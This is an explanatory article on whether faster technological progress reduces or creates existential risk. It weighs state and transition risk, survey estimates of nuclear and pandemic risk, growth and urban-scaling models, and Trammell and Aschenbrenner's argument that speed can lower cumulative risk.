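# Does Faster Technological Progress Reduce Catastrophic Risk or Create It?

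## What is the disagreement about?

Technological progress has made human life longer and richer over the past two centuries. It has also produced nuclear weapons, a warming climate and the first tools for engineering pathogens. Economists, philosophers and technologists disagree about what this record implies for the pace of further progress. Some argue that the world is already in danger and needs better technology soon to escape it. Others argue that speed is now the main danger, because companies and states racing one another have little time to make their inventions safe. The dispute covers technology in general, but artificial intelligence (AI) has become its leading case in recent years.

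Both camps most want to avoid an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines this as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses a slightly broader definition that covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, including an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. Neither definition includes a war or pandemic from which the world recovers, however many people it kills.

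That leaves out some of what people mention when they call for haste. Population ageing, for example, harms societies slowly. Climate change is harder to classify. In an interview about the book, Ord told Andy Fitch that he found it difficult to imagine even severe warming destroying humanity, and that it mattered more because it would leave the world less able to cope with other threats.

### The two arguments

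The argument for speed goes like this:

1. The world in its present condition carries some risk of existential catastrophe every year, and the risk lasts as long as the condition does.
2. Only technology that nobody has yet developed can end that condition.
3. The sooner this technology arrives, the fewer dangerous years the world has to live through.
4. So the world should develop new technology faster.

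The argument against speed goes like this:

1. New technologies are the largest source of existential risk.
2. The danger from a new technology depends on how much care its builders take, and on whether laws and institutions have had time to adjust.
3. Rivalry makes the builders hurry.
4. So speed is itself a danger, and slower progress would be safer.

Both sides can start from the premise that the present is unsafe. Ord, for example, calls the current level of risk unsustainable and expects humanity either to reduce it within a few centuries or to destroy itself, and an advocate of faster progress could fully agree. But Ord thinks the problem is that humanity's wisdom has failed to keep up with its power, and he expects the risk to keep rising if technology accelerates without serious efforts at protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour faster progress, though they grant that new technology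 may raise the risk for a while.

One point of disagreement is whether only new technology can end the danger. Ord partly agrees that it can, because without technology an asteroid or some other natural disaster would eventually wipe us out. For human-made risks, he puts more hope in foresight and better institutions, which take time to develop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety, so progress can itself lead to some of the caution needed.

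The other crux is rivalry. In a technology race, being first is worth so much that each competitor has a reason to cut safety, especially when the front-runner's lead (the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival) is short. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, makes a simple version of this argument about superintelligent AI. A careless developer may finish first because it only has to build the system, while a careful one also has to align the system's goals with human interests. As a historical parallel, he notes that engineers built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s but still have no working fusion power. The argument does not depend on this parallel, which is weak support because a fusion power station is a different machine from a bomb and is harder to build regardless of safety.

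Rivalry between states also matters to Ord. He told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers this century would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk. The worry about institutions grows with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which in turn build the next. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists new weapons, the seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence, and the legal status of digital beings among the problems that would then arrive faster.

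### How risk adds up over time

Premise 1 of the argument for speed is partly a claim about arithmetic. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If $\delta_t$ is the hazard rate at time $t$, the probability of surviving to that time is

$$S_t = e^{-\int_0^t \delta_s \, ds}.$$

Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over all future time, or the area under the hazard rate's curve. It can be larger than 1, so it is not a probability. The higher it is, the lower the chance of long-run survival, and if it is infinite, that chance is zero.

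If the hazard rate is a constant 0.1% a year, the danger is easy to ignore in any single year. But over 1,000 years the yearly risks add up to 1, and the chance of surviving is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. Over 10,000 years it is roughly 1 in 22,000. The chance of surviving forever is zero, and a smaller constant rate would only delay the catastrophe.

Now suppose the rate starts at the same 0.1% but halves every century. Over all future time, the rates add up to only about 0.14, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 87%. But the rate has to fall fast enough. If it falls to a half of its starting value after one century, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, the total still grows without limit, though very slowly, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

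The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, but it is in the range that people in this debate take seriously. Ord's best guess for the twenty-first century is a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, or about 0.18% a year if spread evenly. For the twentieth century he guesses one in a hundred, or about 0.01% a year. He puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, a hundredth of his twentieth-century figure.

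This arithmetic is the strongest part of the case against halting technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that if technology stopped where it is, the hazard rate would stay above zero permanently and long-term survival would be impossible. Going back would not help either. If a shock returned the world to its condition in 1924, when the yearly risk was perhaps much lower, they argue that people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dirty industrialisation again.

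This argument supports advancing eventually much more strongly than it supports hurrying. At a risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay adds about a 1% chance of catastrophe. That is far too much risk to accept if the delay achieves nothing, but well worth accepting if it makes the next big invention five percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Risks of staying and risks of moving

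The benefit of the delay depends on the kind of risk. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition, such as holding nuclear arsenals. A transition risk comes from introducing a new technology and ends once the world has survived the transition. The EA Forum encyclopedia entry *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls the second kind "step risk". Ord uses the distinction in *The Precipice* but prefers the term "transition risk".

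State risk grows the longer we stay in a vulnerable condition. An asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, so there is always a reason to leave that condition quickly. The total risk of a transition does not generally depend on how long the transition takes, so according to the entry there is no general reason to hurry or to wait. Waiting helps if it lets engineers make the transition safer, but if they would learn nothing in the meantime, it only adds state risk.

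The entry associates state risks with natural hazards and transition risks with human-made ones, and infers that most existential risk comes from moving to new states, since most of it is human-made. This inference is too quick because human-made risks can also be state risks. The risk of nuclear war, for example, accumulates each year that nuclear arsenals exist, which is why McAleese classifies it as a state risk. A new technology can also bring both kinds of risk. Gaining the ability to engineer pathogens is a transition, and the risk that someone will misuse that ability continues afterwards. Inventing faster to escape today's state risks can therefore create new ones.

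For AI, the distinction supports arguments both for and against delay. Delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, which lowers the transition risk. But McAleese says that state risks keep accumulating in the meantime, and that the world may face other dangerous steps, such as advanced synthetic biology, without the help of a well-aligned AI. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is large compared with all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is small.

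According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the transition risk of AI. The guide also notes a separate reason for haste, which is that people now alive will probably die within a century and advanced technology might save them. Someone who cares mainly about those people can reasonably want faster progress than someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives.

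### The dispute from 1955 to 2023

Most of these ideas are older than the current debate over AI. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked on nuclear weapons and was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when *Fortune* published his essay *Can we survive technology?* in June 1955. Von Neumann (1955) observed that earlier inventions had mostly extended the area over which people operated, and that this expansion had absorbed the tensions that progress created. By the middle of the century, he wrote, technology was reaching the limit set by the Earth's size, and a minor advance in nuclear weapons might decide a conflict before an opponent could devise a countermeasure.

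Von Neumann fits neither camp entirely, because he blamed the crisis on the speed of progress but thought nobody could stop it. He rejected the obvious remedy, a ban, arguing that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them, and that the harmful ones have military value, which gives an advantage to whoever breaks the ban. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and an authority able to provide it could exist only if the nations had already settled their quarrels. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He thought the only option left was a long series of small, correct decisions.

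The debate's best-known phrase, "time of perils", comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagines many planets on which intelligent beings discover science and enter such a time, which some survive and others do not. The phrase now refers to the hypothesis that risk is unusually high today and will fall to a low level if humanity survives this period. Sagan also remarked that the technology that first lets a species wipe itself out also first lets it travel to other planets.

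Both camps have taken up the idea. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if the hazard rate is high today, the only hope of a long future is that the period of danger is temporary, and they want to get through it quickly. But the civilisations that survive in Sagan's passage do so by placing limits on what may be done, which sounds more like the opposing view. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also acknowledge the criticism that people have mostly just asserted that the perils will pass.

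Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed what von Neumann had refused to conclude, that people should give up some lines of research altogether. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 *Wired* article, he warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves, and that small groups could misuse these technologies without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require.

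In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about superintelligent AI, wrote in *Time* that six months was far too little and called for an indefinite worldwide halt. Later that year, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI would cause deaths. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see the call for a pause as the revival of a sentiment that dates back at least to the Club of Rome's 1972 report on the limits to growth. They think the trade-off between progress and survival is usually an illusion.

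### Whether, how fast, and in what order

People who argue about such a letter are often answering different questions: whether to develop a technology at all, how fast to develop it, or whether it should arrive before or after other technologies. Joy addressed the first question, and for some technologies his answer was no. The 2023 letter proposed only a delay. A milder proposal about speed is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

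Evidence that a technology is worth having doesn't settle whether to have it this decade or the next, and confusing the two questions damages the argument. Advocates of speed point to two centuries of falling child mortality and rising incomes. That record is impressive, and it is a good reply to somebody who wants to give up technology, but Ord does not want to. He writes that humanity cannot achieve its potential without technology, and he still worries about the pace.

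The speed of technological progress is easy to confuse with the order in which technologies arrive. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's central result, acceleration means moving faster along a given path of development, with all technologies speeding up together. Real decisions rarely change the pace of every technology at once. A government that subsidises or restricts AI changes the pace of one technology but not the others, so it also changes their order. McAleese's argument about delay includes a worry about order, that synthetic biology might arrive before an AI able to defend against it.

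Those who focus on the order in which technologies arrive favor differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones instead of changing the overall pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the overall pace would. Von Neumann would have doubted that this could work, because in his experience even military secrecy kept techniques apart for only perhaps five years. But he was thinking of bans, which have to hold permanently, whereas a delay has to last only until a vaccine is ready, and five years might be enough for some vaccines.

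## Is the present state of the world unsustainable?

The argument for faster progress starts from the claim that the world cannot safely stay as it is. Some people mean that the world faces a hazard, such as nuclear war, that could happen in any year. Others mean that it is using up something it cannot easily replace, such as the atmosphere's remaining room for carbon dioxide. Still others believe that modern societies depend on new inventions and would decline without them. The claim could be true in all three senses without being a reason to hurry. A treaty might remove the hazard, and a society that will always need new inventions may get them soon enough at the present pace.

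### A hazard that lasts

Natural causes pose very little danger of human extinction. In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated an upper limit on this risk from how long humans have survived. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old. If its annual risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 870,000, it would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. This method doesn't require knowing how often asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt.

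Nuclear weapons are too new for the same method to give a reassuring limit. By the same standard, eighty-one years without a nuclear war rule out only yearly risks above about 3%. Researchers ask people for their judgement instead.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind, which asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among 110 nuclear experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 10% among 401 members of the US public. The experts disagreed widely, and the middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 18.5%. Those who gave high probabilities cited conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technologies and the decay of arms control. Those who gave low probabilities cited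 the long record of deterrence, and some doubted that a war would reach enough large cities to kill 10 million people.

There is even less historical evidence on engineered pandemics. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also took part in the nuclear survey, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if large language models acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model, based on historical cases and expert opinion, that covers only attackers working alone. It puts the yearly chance that one of them causes an epidemic at 0.15%, or 1.0% if AI gave many more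 science graduates the necessary skills.

The table converts these estimates into yearly rates and lists them alongside two from Ord's *The Precipice*. The conversion assumes the risk is spread evenly over the period each estimate covers.

| Event | Who made the estimate | Source | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people | Nuclear experts | Williams and colleagues | 0.24% |
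| Same | Superforecasters | Williams and colleagues | 0.05% |
| Human-caused epidemic kills 100,000 people | Biology and biosecurity experts | *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* | 0.3% |
| Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics | Ord | *The Precipice* | 0.03% |
| Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | Ord | *The Precipice* | 0.001% |
| Extinction from natural causes | Inferred from survival so far | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Below 0.00012% |

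None of the survey figures deserves much trust beyond its order of magnitude. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. Two years later, a different group of superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill 10 million people by 2045. The far worse event was therefore rated more likely, and the five-year difference in deadlines is too small to explain this. The ranking of threats also varies between sources. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about thirty times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. But *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament ranked biological risk lowest of the three human-made threats they were asked about,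 behind AI and nuclear weapons.

Some evidence favours the lower numbers. In mid-2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work, and forecasters tried to predict the results. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters did better than specialists in biosecurity and virology. Most forecasters also slightly lowered their estimates of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. But this was a single trial, used models that are now old, and did not address nuclear war.

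Severity is a bigger problem for the argument for speed. A war that killed 10 million people would leave about 99.9% of humanity alive, so it wouldn't by itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord's estimate of the chance of a nuclear war that causes an existential catastrophe is more than two hundred times lower than the nuclear experts' estimate of the chance of one that kills 10 million people. Using the experts' number in an argument about humanity's survival confuses these two risks.

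Most of Ord's own total of 1 in 6 for this century comes, in his view, from technology that was still immature or missing when he wrote. Unaligned AI, at 1 in 10, and engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30, make up about four-fifths of it, while nuclear war and climate change get about 1 in 1,000 each. The state risk from the nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions of 2020 is therefore small by comparison, perhaps 0.002% a year. At that rate, taking ten years longer to escape it would add about a 0.02% chance of existential catastrophe. Part of the pandemic risk probably belongs to the present as well, which would make the figure higher. Even so, the full 1 in 6 overstates the risk of staying at the present level of technology.

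Ord's estimates have changed since then. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) thought the risk from climate change was falling, thanks to progress on emissions and a better understanding of how far the climate will warm. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

The last legal restraint on the arms race, the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. Africanews' *US Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026) reports that it had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. In September 2025, Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year, though without verification, and President Trump said the proposal sounded like a good idea. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he apparently never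 responded to it before the deadline. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that they announced no concrete agreement on weapons, and that China still wants the other two to cut their much larger arsenals first.

It's hard to see which invention would end this hazard. The nuclear experts were asked about policies, and they thought that six of them together would halve the risk of a catastrophe by 2045. The two favourites were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median expert expected to cut the risk by 25%, and reviews by each of these states of how a launch could happen by accident or mistake, which would cut it by 20%. Neither needs a scientific breakthrough. The experts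 gave each only a 15% chance of adoption, so what is missing is the will to do it. Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for the three powers at Shenzhen, which is a step towards the first policy. (Summits as such did not change the median participant's forecast.)

Even if the hazard were halved, the risk would still add up over the centuries, so policy may have to go much further than these six measures, or technology may eventually have to help. That is a reason to keep working on the problem, but it gives little support to faster progress across the board, which would also bring new weapons.

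Technology can do more to reduce the risk of engineered pandemics, because better vaccines and earlier detection would help. But much of the available protection comes from rules. The biology experts expected mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, combined with safeguards on AI models, to reduce the AI-assisted risk from 1.5% to about 0.4% a year. That would undo most of the increase from AI, but the original 0.3% would remain.

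Extinction from natural causes is the one lasting hazard that only technology can remove, and it is also the least urgent. The risk is 1 in 870,000 a year, so waiting a century for that technology would mean about a 0.01% chance of extinction.

### Stocks that run down

A state risk can stay the same for centuries, but a shrinking stock leaves limited time to act. Carbon dioxide is the standard example. Warming depends mainly on the total amount that people have ever emitted, so any temperature target implies a budget for total emissions. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of climate scientists, estimated that the world could emit another 170 billion tonnes and keep an even chance of holding warming to 1.5°C. At the 2025 rate, that budget would last about four years, and the budget for 2°C about 25 years.

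A tighter deadline to some extent weakens the case for faster invention. A new energy technology usually takes decades to get from a prototype to a large share of the market, so next year's inventions will do little for a carbon budget that lasts four years. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that technologies already on the market could deliver about 65% of the cuts needed for net zero emissions by 2050. The other 35% depended on technologies still in development, down from nearly half in the agency's 2021 estimate. So the near-term goal depends on building what exists, and the long-term goal also requires continued invention. Faster invention would help with the remaining third, but this is a reason to speed up relevant technologies, such as clean steel and better batteries, rather than all technologies at once.

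The planetary boundaries framework applies the same idea more widely. Earth scientists set limits for nine natural processes, including biodiversity loss, the use of fresh water and the flow of fertiliser into rivers and seas. The *Planetary Health Check* of September 2025, led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, judged that the world had crossed seven of the nine, most recently the limit for ocean acidification. The world has been past several of these limits for decades. The scientists set them cautiously, at the edge of what they consider a safe zone, so crossing one raises the risk of serious damage without making collapse imminent.

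The ozone layer is one of the two that remain within bounds. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying it, and the layer has been slowly recovering. Industry had to develop substitutes, but the treaty gave companies a reason to bring them to market, and no general acceleration of technological progress was necessary.

Antibiotics are closer to a literal stock. Each use of a drug favours the bacteria that can survive it, so the supply of effective drugs runs down unless chemists develop new ones. The GRAM Project, an international research group, estimated in *The Lancet* in 2024 that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and would cause 1.91 million in 2050 on current trends. Continued invention is needed because no policy will stop bacteria from evolving.

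But the same study also estimated that better care for severe infections and wider access to antibiotics could avert 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while a steady supply of new drugs against the most troublesome class of bacteria could avert 11 million. The comparison isn't quite even, because the larger figure includes people who die of ordinary infections that existing drugs could cure. It still suggests that, for now, making better use of existing treatments would save the most lives. Slow science is also not the only reason for the shortage of new drugs. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year, because doctors rightly keep such drugs in reserve and so buy very little of them. Faster research would not have prevented this. A different way of paying for antibiotics would help, and several governments have begun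 to experiment with one.

### What happens if invention stops?

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the best-known version of the claim that civilisation depends on continued innovation. *What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill, 2022) compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope. A climber who stays still will eventually tire and fall, so the only safe course is to carry on to the top. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, he argues, the world would have gone on burning coal and oil, with no clean alternatives, until it either ran out of them or wrecked the climate.

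MacAskill's argument is good, but it mostly supports not stopping technological progress, and moving too fast can also lead to catastrophe. Aschenbrenner's *The Risks of Stagnation* draws the stronger conclusion that faster growth makes long-run survival more likely, but this conclusion depends on the further claim that richer societies spend more on safety.

Is there any danger that innovation will stop of its own accord? The economist Charles Jones thinks there might be, because people produce ideas and the number of people may soon start to fall. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses a model whose simplest version has one moving part. If $A$ is the stock of useful ideas and $N$ the population, the stock grows at the rate

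$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \alpha N,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how productive people are at finding new ideas. With a constant population, $A$ grows exponentially and living standards rise forever. With a population that shrinks by a constant percentage each year, the growth rate of ideas shrinks by the same percentage, and the growth still to come adds up to a finite amount. Suppose ideas are growing at 2% a year when the population begins to fall by 1% a year. The remaining growth rates sum to $0.02/0.01 = 2$, so the stock of ideas can never exceed $e^2$, or about 7.4 times its starting level. Jones also considers the evidence that new ideas are becoming harder to find, which lowers the ceiling. Living standards end up level while the population dwindles towards nothing.

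In 2024 the United Nations projected that world population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. More than half of all countries already had birth rates too low to keep their populations steady without immigration. So the premise is realistic, but the danger is generations away, and income per person would level off rather than crash. Faster progress doesn't remove the cause either, since in Jones's model a higher $\alpha$ only raises the ceiling. Removing it takes a stable population or machines that can do research in place of people. MacAskill also considers such machines the most likely escape from stagnation. This is a reason to develop that particular kind of AI sometime before the end of the century, which leaves plenty of time to do it carefully.

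### Why each rescue has to come sooner

A more alarming theory comes from physicists who study cities. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007), Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, among them the physicist Geoffrey West, collected data on hundreds of cities, mostly American ones, and compared each quantity with population. They found that it usually followed a power law,

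$$Y = Y_0 N^{\beta},$$

where $Y$ is the city's total of something, $N$ is its population and $Y_0$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ depends on what is being measured. For roads, cables and petrol stations it is around 0.8, so a city twice as large needs less than twice as many. For wages, patents and other products of social contact it is more than 1, typically between 1.1 and 1.3. With $\beta = 1.2$, a doubling of population multiplies output by about 2.3, so each person produces about 15% more. Serious crime and new AIDS cases follow the same pattern.

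The next step is to ask what a city does with its output. Bettencourt and colleagues assume that it has two uses. Keeping one person going costs $R$ per unit of time, and adding a new person costs $E$. Whatever the city doesn't spend on upkeep goes into growth:

$$Y_0 N^{\beta} = RN + E\frac{dN}{dt}.$$

Solving for the growth of the population and dividing by $N$ gives the percentage rate at which the city grows:

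$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{Y_0}{E}N^{\beta-1} - \frac{R}{E}.$$

How the city grows depends on $\beta$. If $\beta$ equals 1, the $N$ on the right-hand side disappears and the city grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If $\beta$ is less than 1, the growth rate falls as the city gets larger, until upkeep uses all the output and growth stops, as it does in an adult animal. If $\beta$ is more than 1, and the city initially produces more than its upkeep requires, the growth rate rises as the city gets larger.

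Growth of this last kind reaches infinity on a definite date. If we ignore upkeep and take $\beta = 1.2$ again, each doubling of the population raises the growth rate by 15%, so the next doubling takes 87% as long. If the first takes 20 years, the second takes 17.4, the third 15.2, and so on. The lengths of these infinitely many doublings form a geometric series that adds up to about 155 years. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, because its doublings all take the same time.

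With upkeep included, the time left before the population becomes infinite is

$$t_c = -\frac{E}{(\beta-1)R}\ln\left(1-\frac{R}{Y_0}N_0^{1-\beta}\right) \approx \frac{E}{(\beta-1)Y_0}\cdot\frac{1}{N_0^{\beta-1}},$$

where $N_0$ is the population at the start and the approximation holds when upkeep takes only a small part of the output. No city will ever have infinitely many people, of course. It will run short of resources first, and when that happens output per person drops. If it drops below the cost of upkeep, the equation goes into reverse and the population collapses.

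According to Bettencourt and colleagues, growth can continue only if an innovation is big enough to change the constants and start a new cycle. In a talk recorded in the Centre for Liveable Cities' *Growth, innovation, economies of scale and the pace of life*, West gives the discovery of iron, the Industrial Revolution and the computer as examples. But each new cycle begins with a larger population than the last. Since $N_0$ is in the denominator, the new $t_c$ is shorter and the next innovation must come sooner, unless the constants change enough to make up for it. The 2007 paper puts $t_c$ at roughly 50 years for a city of one million people. With $\beta = 1.2$, the same formula gives about 32 years for ten million.

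This argument only partly supports faster technology. A society in this position does have to keep innovating faster, but an invention that raises output per person increases $Y_0$, which makes the population grow faster and brings the next deadline closer. Faster innovation can help the society meet each deadline but can never free it from them. The equation also assumes that people use their surplus to increase the population. If they used it for leisure or medicine instead, $N$ would stay constant and the equation would imply no deadline.

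That assumption is also where the theory fits the world least well. The 2007 paper cites the history of world population as support, and the fit was good until about 1960. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve of the same family to the historical figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion. Population growth had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. It slowed because people in richer, more urban societies had fewer children, not because of famine or a well-timed invention. The equation assumes instead that people with a surplus have more children.

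The result is also hard to extend from cities to a whole civilisation. Big cities benefit partly from attracting ambitious and well-educated people from smaller places, which the world as a whole cannot do. Bettencourt and colleagues also mostly compared different cities at a single time, which doesn't establish how one city changes as it grows. *From Global Scaling to the Dynamics of Individual Cities* (Depersin and Barthelemy, 2018) tracked traffic delays in 101 American cities over three decades and found that individual cities did not move along the curve that fits all of them together.

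Even the exponents are in doubt. Arcaute and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws*, redrew the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in many different ways and found that most of the exponents were close to $\beta = 1$ or changed with the boundary. This matters because, if $\beta$ is exactly 1, the model no longer predicts that growth will reach infinity at a finite date.

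The 2007 paper suggested that its conclusions very likely applied to companies too, but West later found that they don't, according to a Long Now Foundation summary of one of his talks. Companies start out innovative, like cities, but their profits and assets don't keep pace with their size, and they age and die like animals. If the result doesn't hold for companies, there is no strong reason to expect it to hold for a civilisation.

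None of this refutes the looser idea that growth uses up resources and that invention has repeatedly found new ones. The EDF's *How do we bridge the gap between growing cities and finite resources?* (2013) reasonably applies West's argument to water and food in this looser form. But the evidence doesn't support the accelerating timetable, which is the only part of the theory that requires ever-faster technological progress.

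### Who concludes that the world should hurry?

Some prominent people do argue that technology must advance faster because the present state of the world is unsustainable. Andreessen makes the most sweeping case in his 2023 manifesto. He writes that societies "grow or die", and that those that stop growing turn to infighting and eventually collapse. He thinks growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source. He also believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology created.

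The first part of Andreessen's argument is close to Jones's, but Jones's model ends in a plateau rather than a collapse, and Andreessen offers little evidence for a collapse. His only separate argument for needing technology faster, rather than just needing it, is that he thinks people would die if it were delayed.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, made a narrower case at a conference on AI and energy in Washington in October 2024. Asked about the electricity that AI consumes, he said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than constrain it. His argument does explain why policy with existing tools won't be enough. But whatever AI invents will also need factories, permits and power lines, and building them takes the organisation he says the world lacks. Schmidt could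 fairly reply that cheap technology needs less organising. The price of solar panels fell by around 90% in the 2010s, and they spread even in countries with hardly any climate policy. That supports his case, though the price fell mostly because of mass production, helped greatly by subsidies.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has said that he would be very worried about society today if he didn't know that something as transformative as AI was coming. His remark is about needing AI and is compatible with wanting it later, though people sometimes quote it as a call for haste. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace than he expected would be better for society, but that achieving it would take coordination.

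The same premise can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Schiffer (2022), in *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, accepts Ord's view that the current level of risk is unsustainable and considers how large quantum computers would affect it. These machines could simulate molecules that are far too complex for ordinary computers, which would speed up research in chemistry, materials and medicine, and with it technological progress in general. Schiffer reasons that technology created most of today's risk and that learning to control it responsibly may take decades. If invention speeds up in the meantime and governance doesn't, the risk rises. He also worries, for instance, that simulation might make it easier to design more dangerous viruses, or give a misaligned AI a way to do physical research without a laboratory.

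Schiffer also considers the objection that halting technology would itself be an existential risk. He grants that this may be true of technology as a whole but denies that it is true of any one field. Nuclear fusion made the hydrogen bomb possible. A fusion power station would be useful, but humanity could manage without one because there are other sources of clean energy. A government could therefore restrict a field that does more harm than good without stopping progress.

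His weak point is how he weighs risks against benefits. He thinks the risks of quantum computing should count for much more, because an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. That's fair when the benefit is a cheaper fertiliser, but not when it is a vaccine that prevents an existential catastrophe, because the stakes are then the same on both sides. He lists vaccines among the possible benefits himself. He also assumes that governance would not improve as technology sped up, whereas Aschenbrenner assumes that it would. This difference over how societies respond explains more of their disagreement than their views on the present level of risk do.

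## When does faster progress lower the total risk?

Aschenbrenner's confidence that societies will respond to danger comes from a formal model in the paper *Existential Risk and Growth*. He wrote the first draft alone as a student at Columbia University in September 2019, and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued it as a working paper in 2020. He and the economist Philip Trammell published a new version with a simpler model in December 2024 and revised it in December 2025.

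All the versions support the claim that faster progress can raise the risk of catastrophe for a long time and still lower the chance that one ever happens. One reason is that a faster world spends fewer years in each dangerous condition. The other is that richer people will pay more to stay alive. The 2024 text is the best place to start because it treats these two reasons separately.

### Fewer years at each dangerous level

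Trammell and Aschenbrenner first imagine a world where the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If $A_t$ is that level at time $t$, the hazard rate is

$$\delta_t = \delta(A_t).$$

$A$ covers everything people know how to do, so a given level can include both the ability to engineer a pathogen and the ability to detect it early. The risk may rise or fall as $A$ grows, but it never reaches zero.

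Suppose the world has to pass through a level of technology with a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.1%, and then one with 0.2%, before it reaches a level that is practically safe. If it spends 20 years at each, the yearly risks add up to 0.06, which means about a 5.8% chance of catastrophe. At twice the speed, it spends 10 years at each, and the chance falls to about 3%. People living through the faster version would still have reason to be alarmed, because in the eleventh year they would face a risk of 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

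The general proof adds up the risk level by level instead of year by year. If $\dot{A}$ is the amount by which technology advances per year, then $1/\dot{A}$ is the number of years that the world spends on each unit of technology. Cumulative risk, $X$, is therefore

$$X = \int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \delta(A)\,\frac{1}{\dot{A}}\,dA.$$

Speed appears only in the denominator of the second integral, so moving faster through any range of technology lowers the risk from that range and leaves the risk from other ranges unchanged. A sudden jump forward removes the risk from the range it skips.

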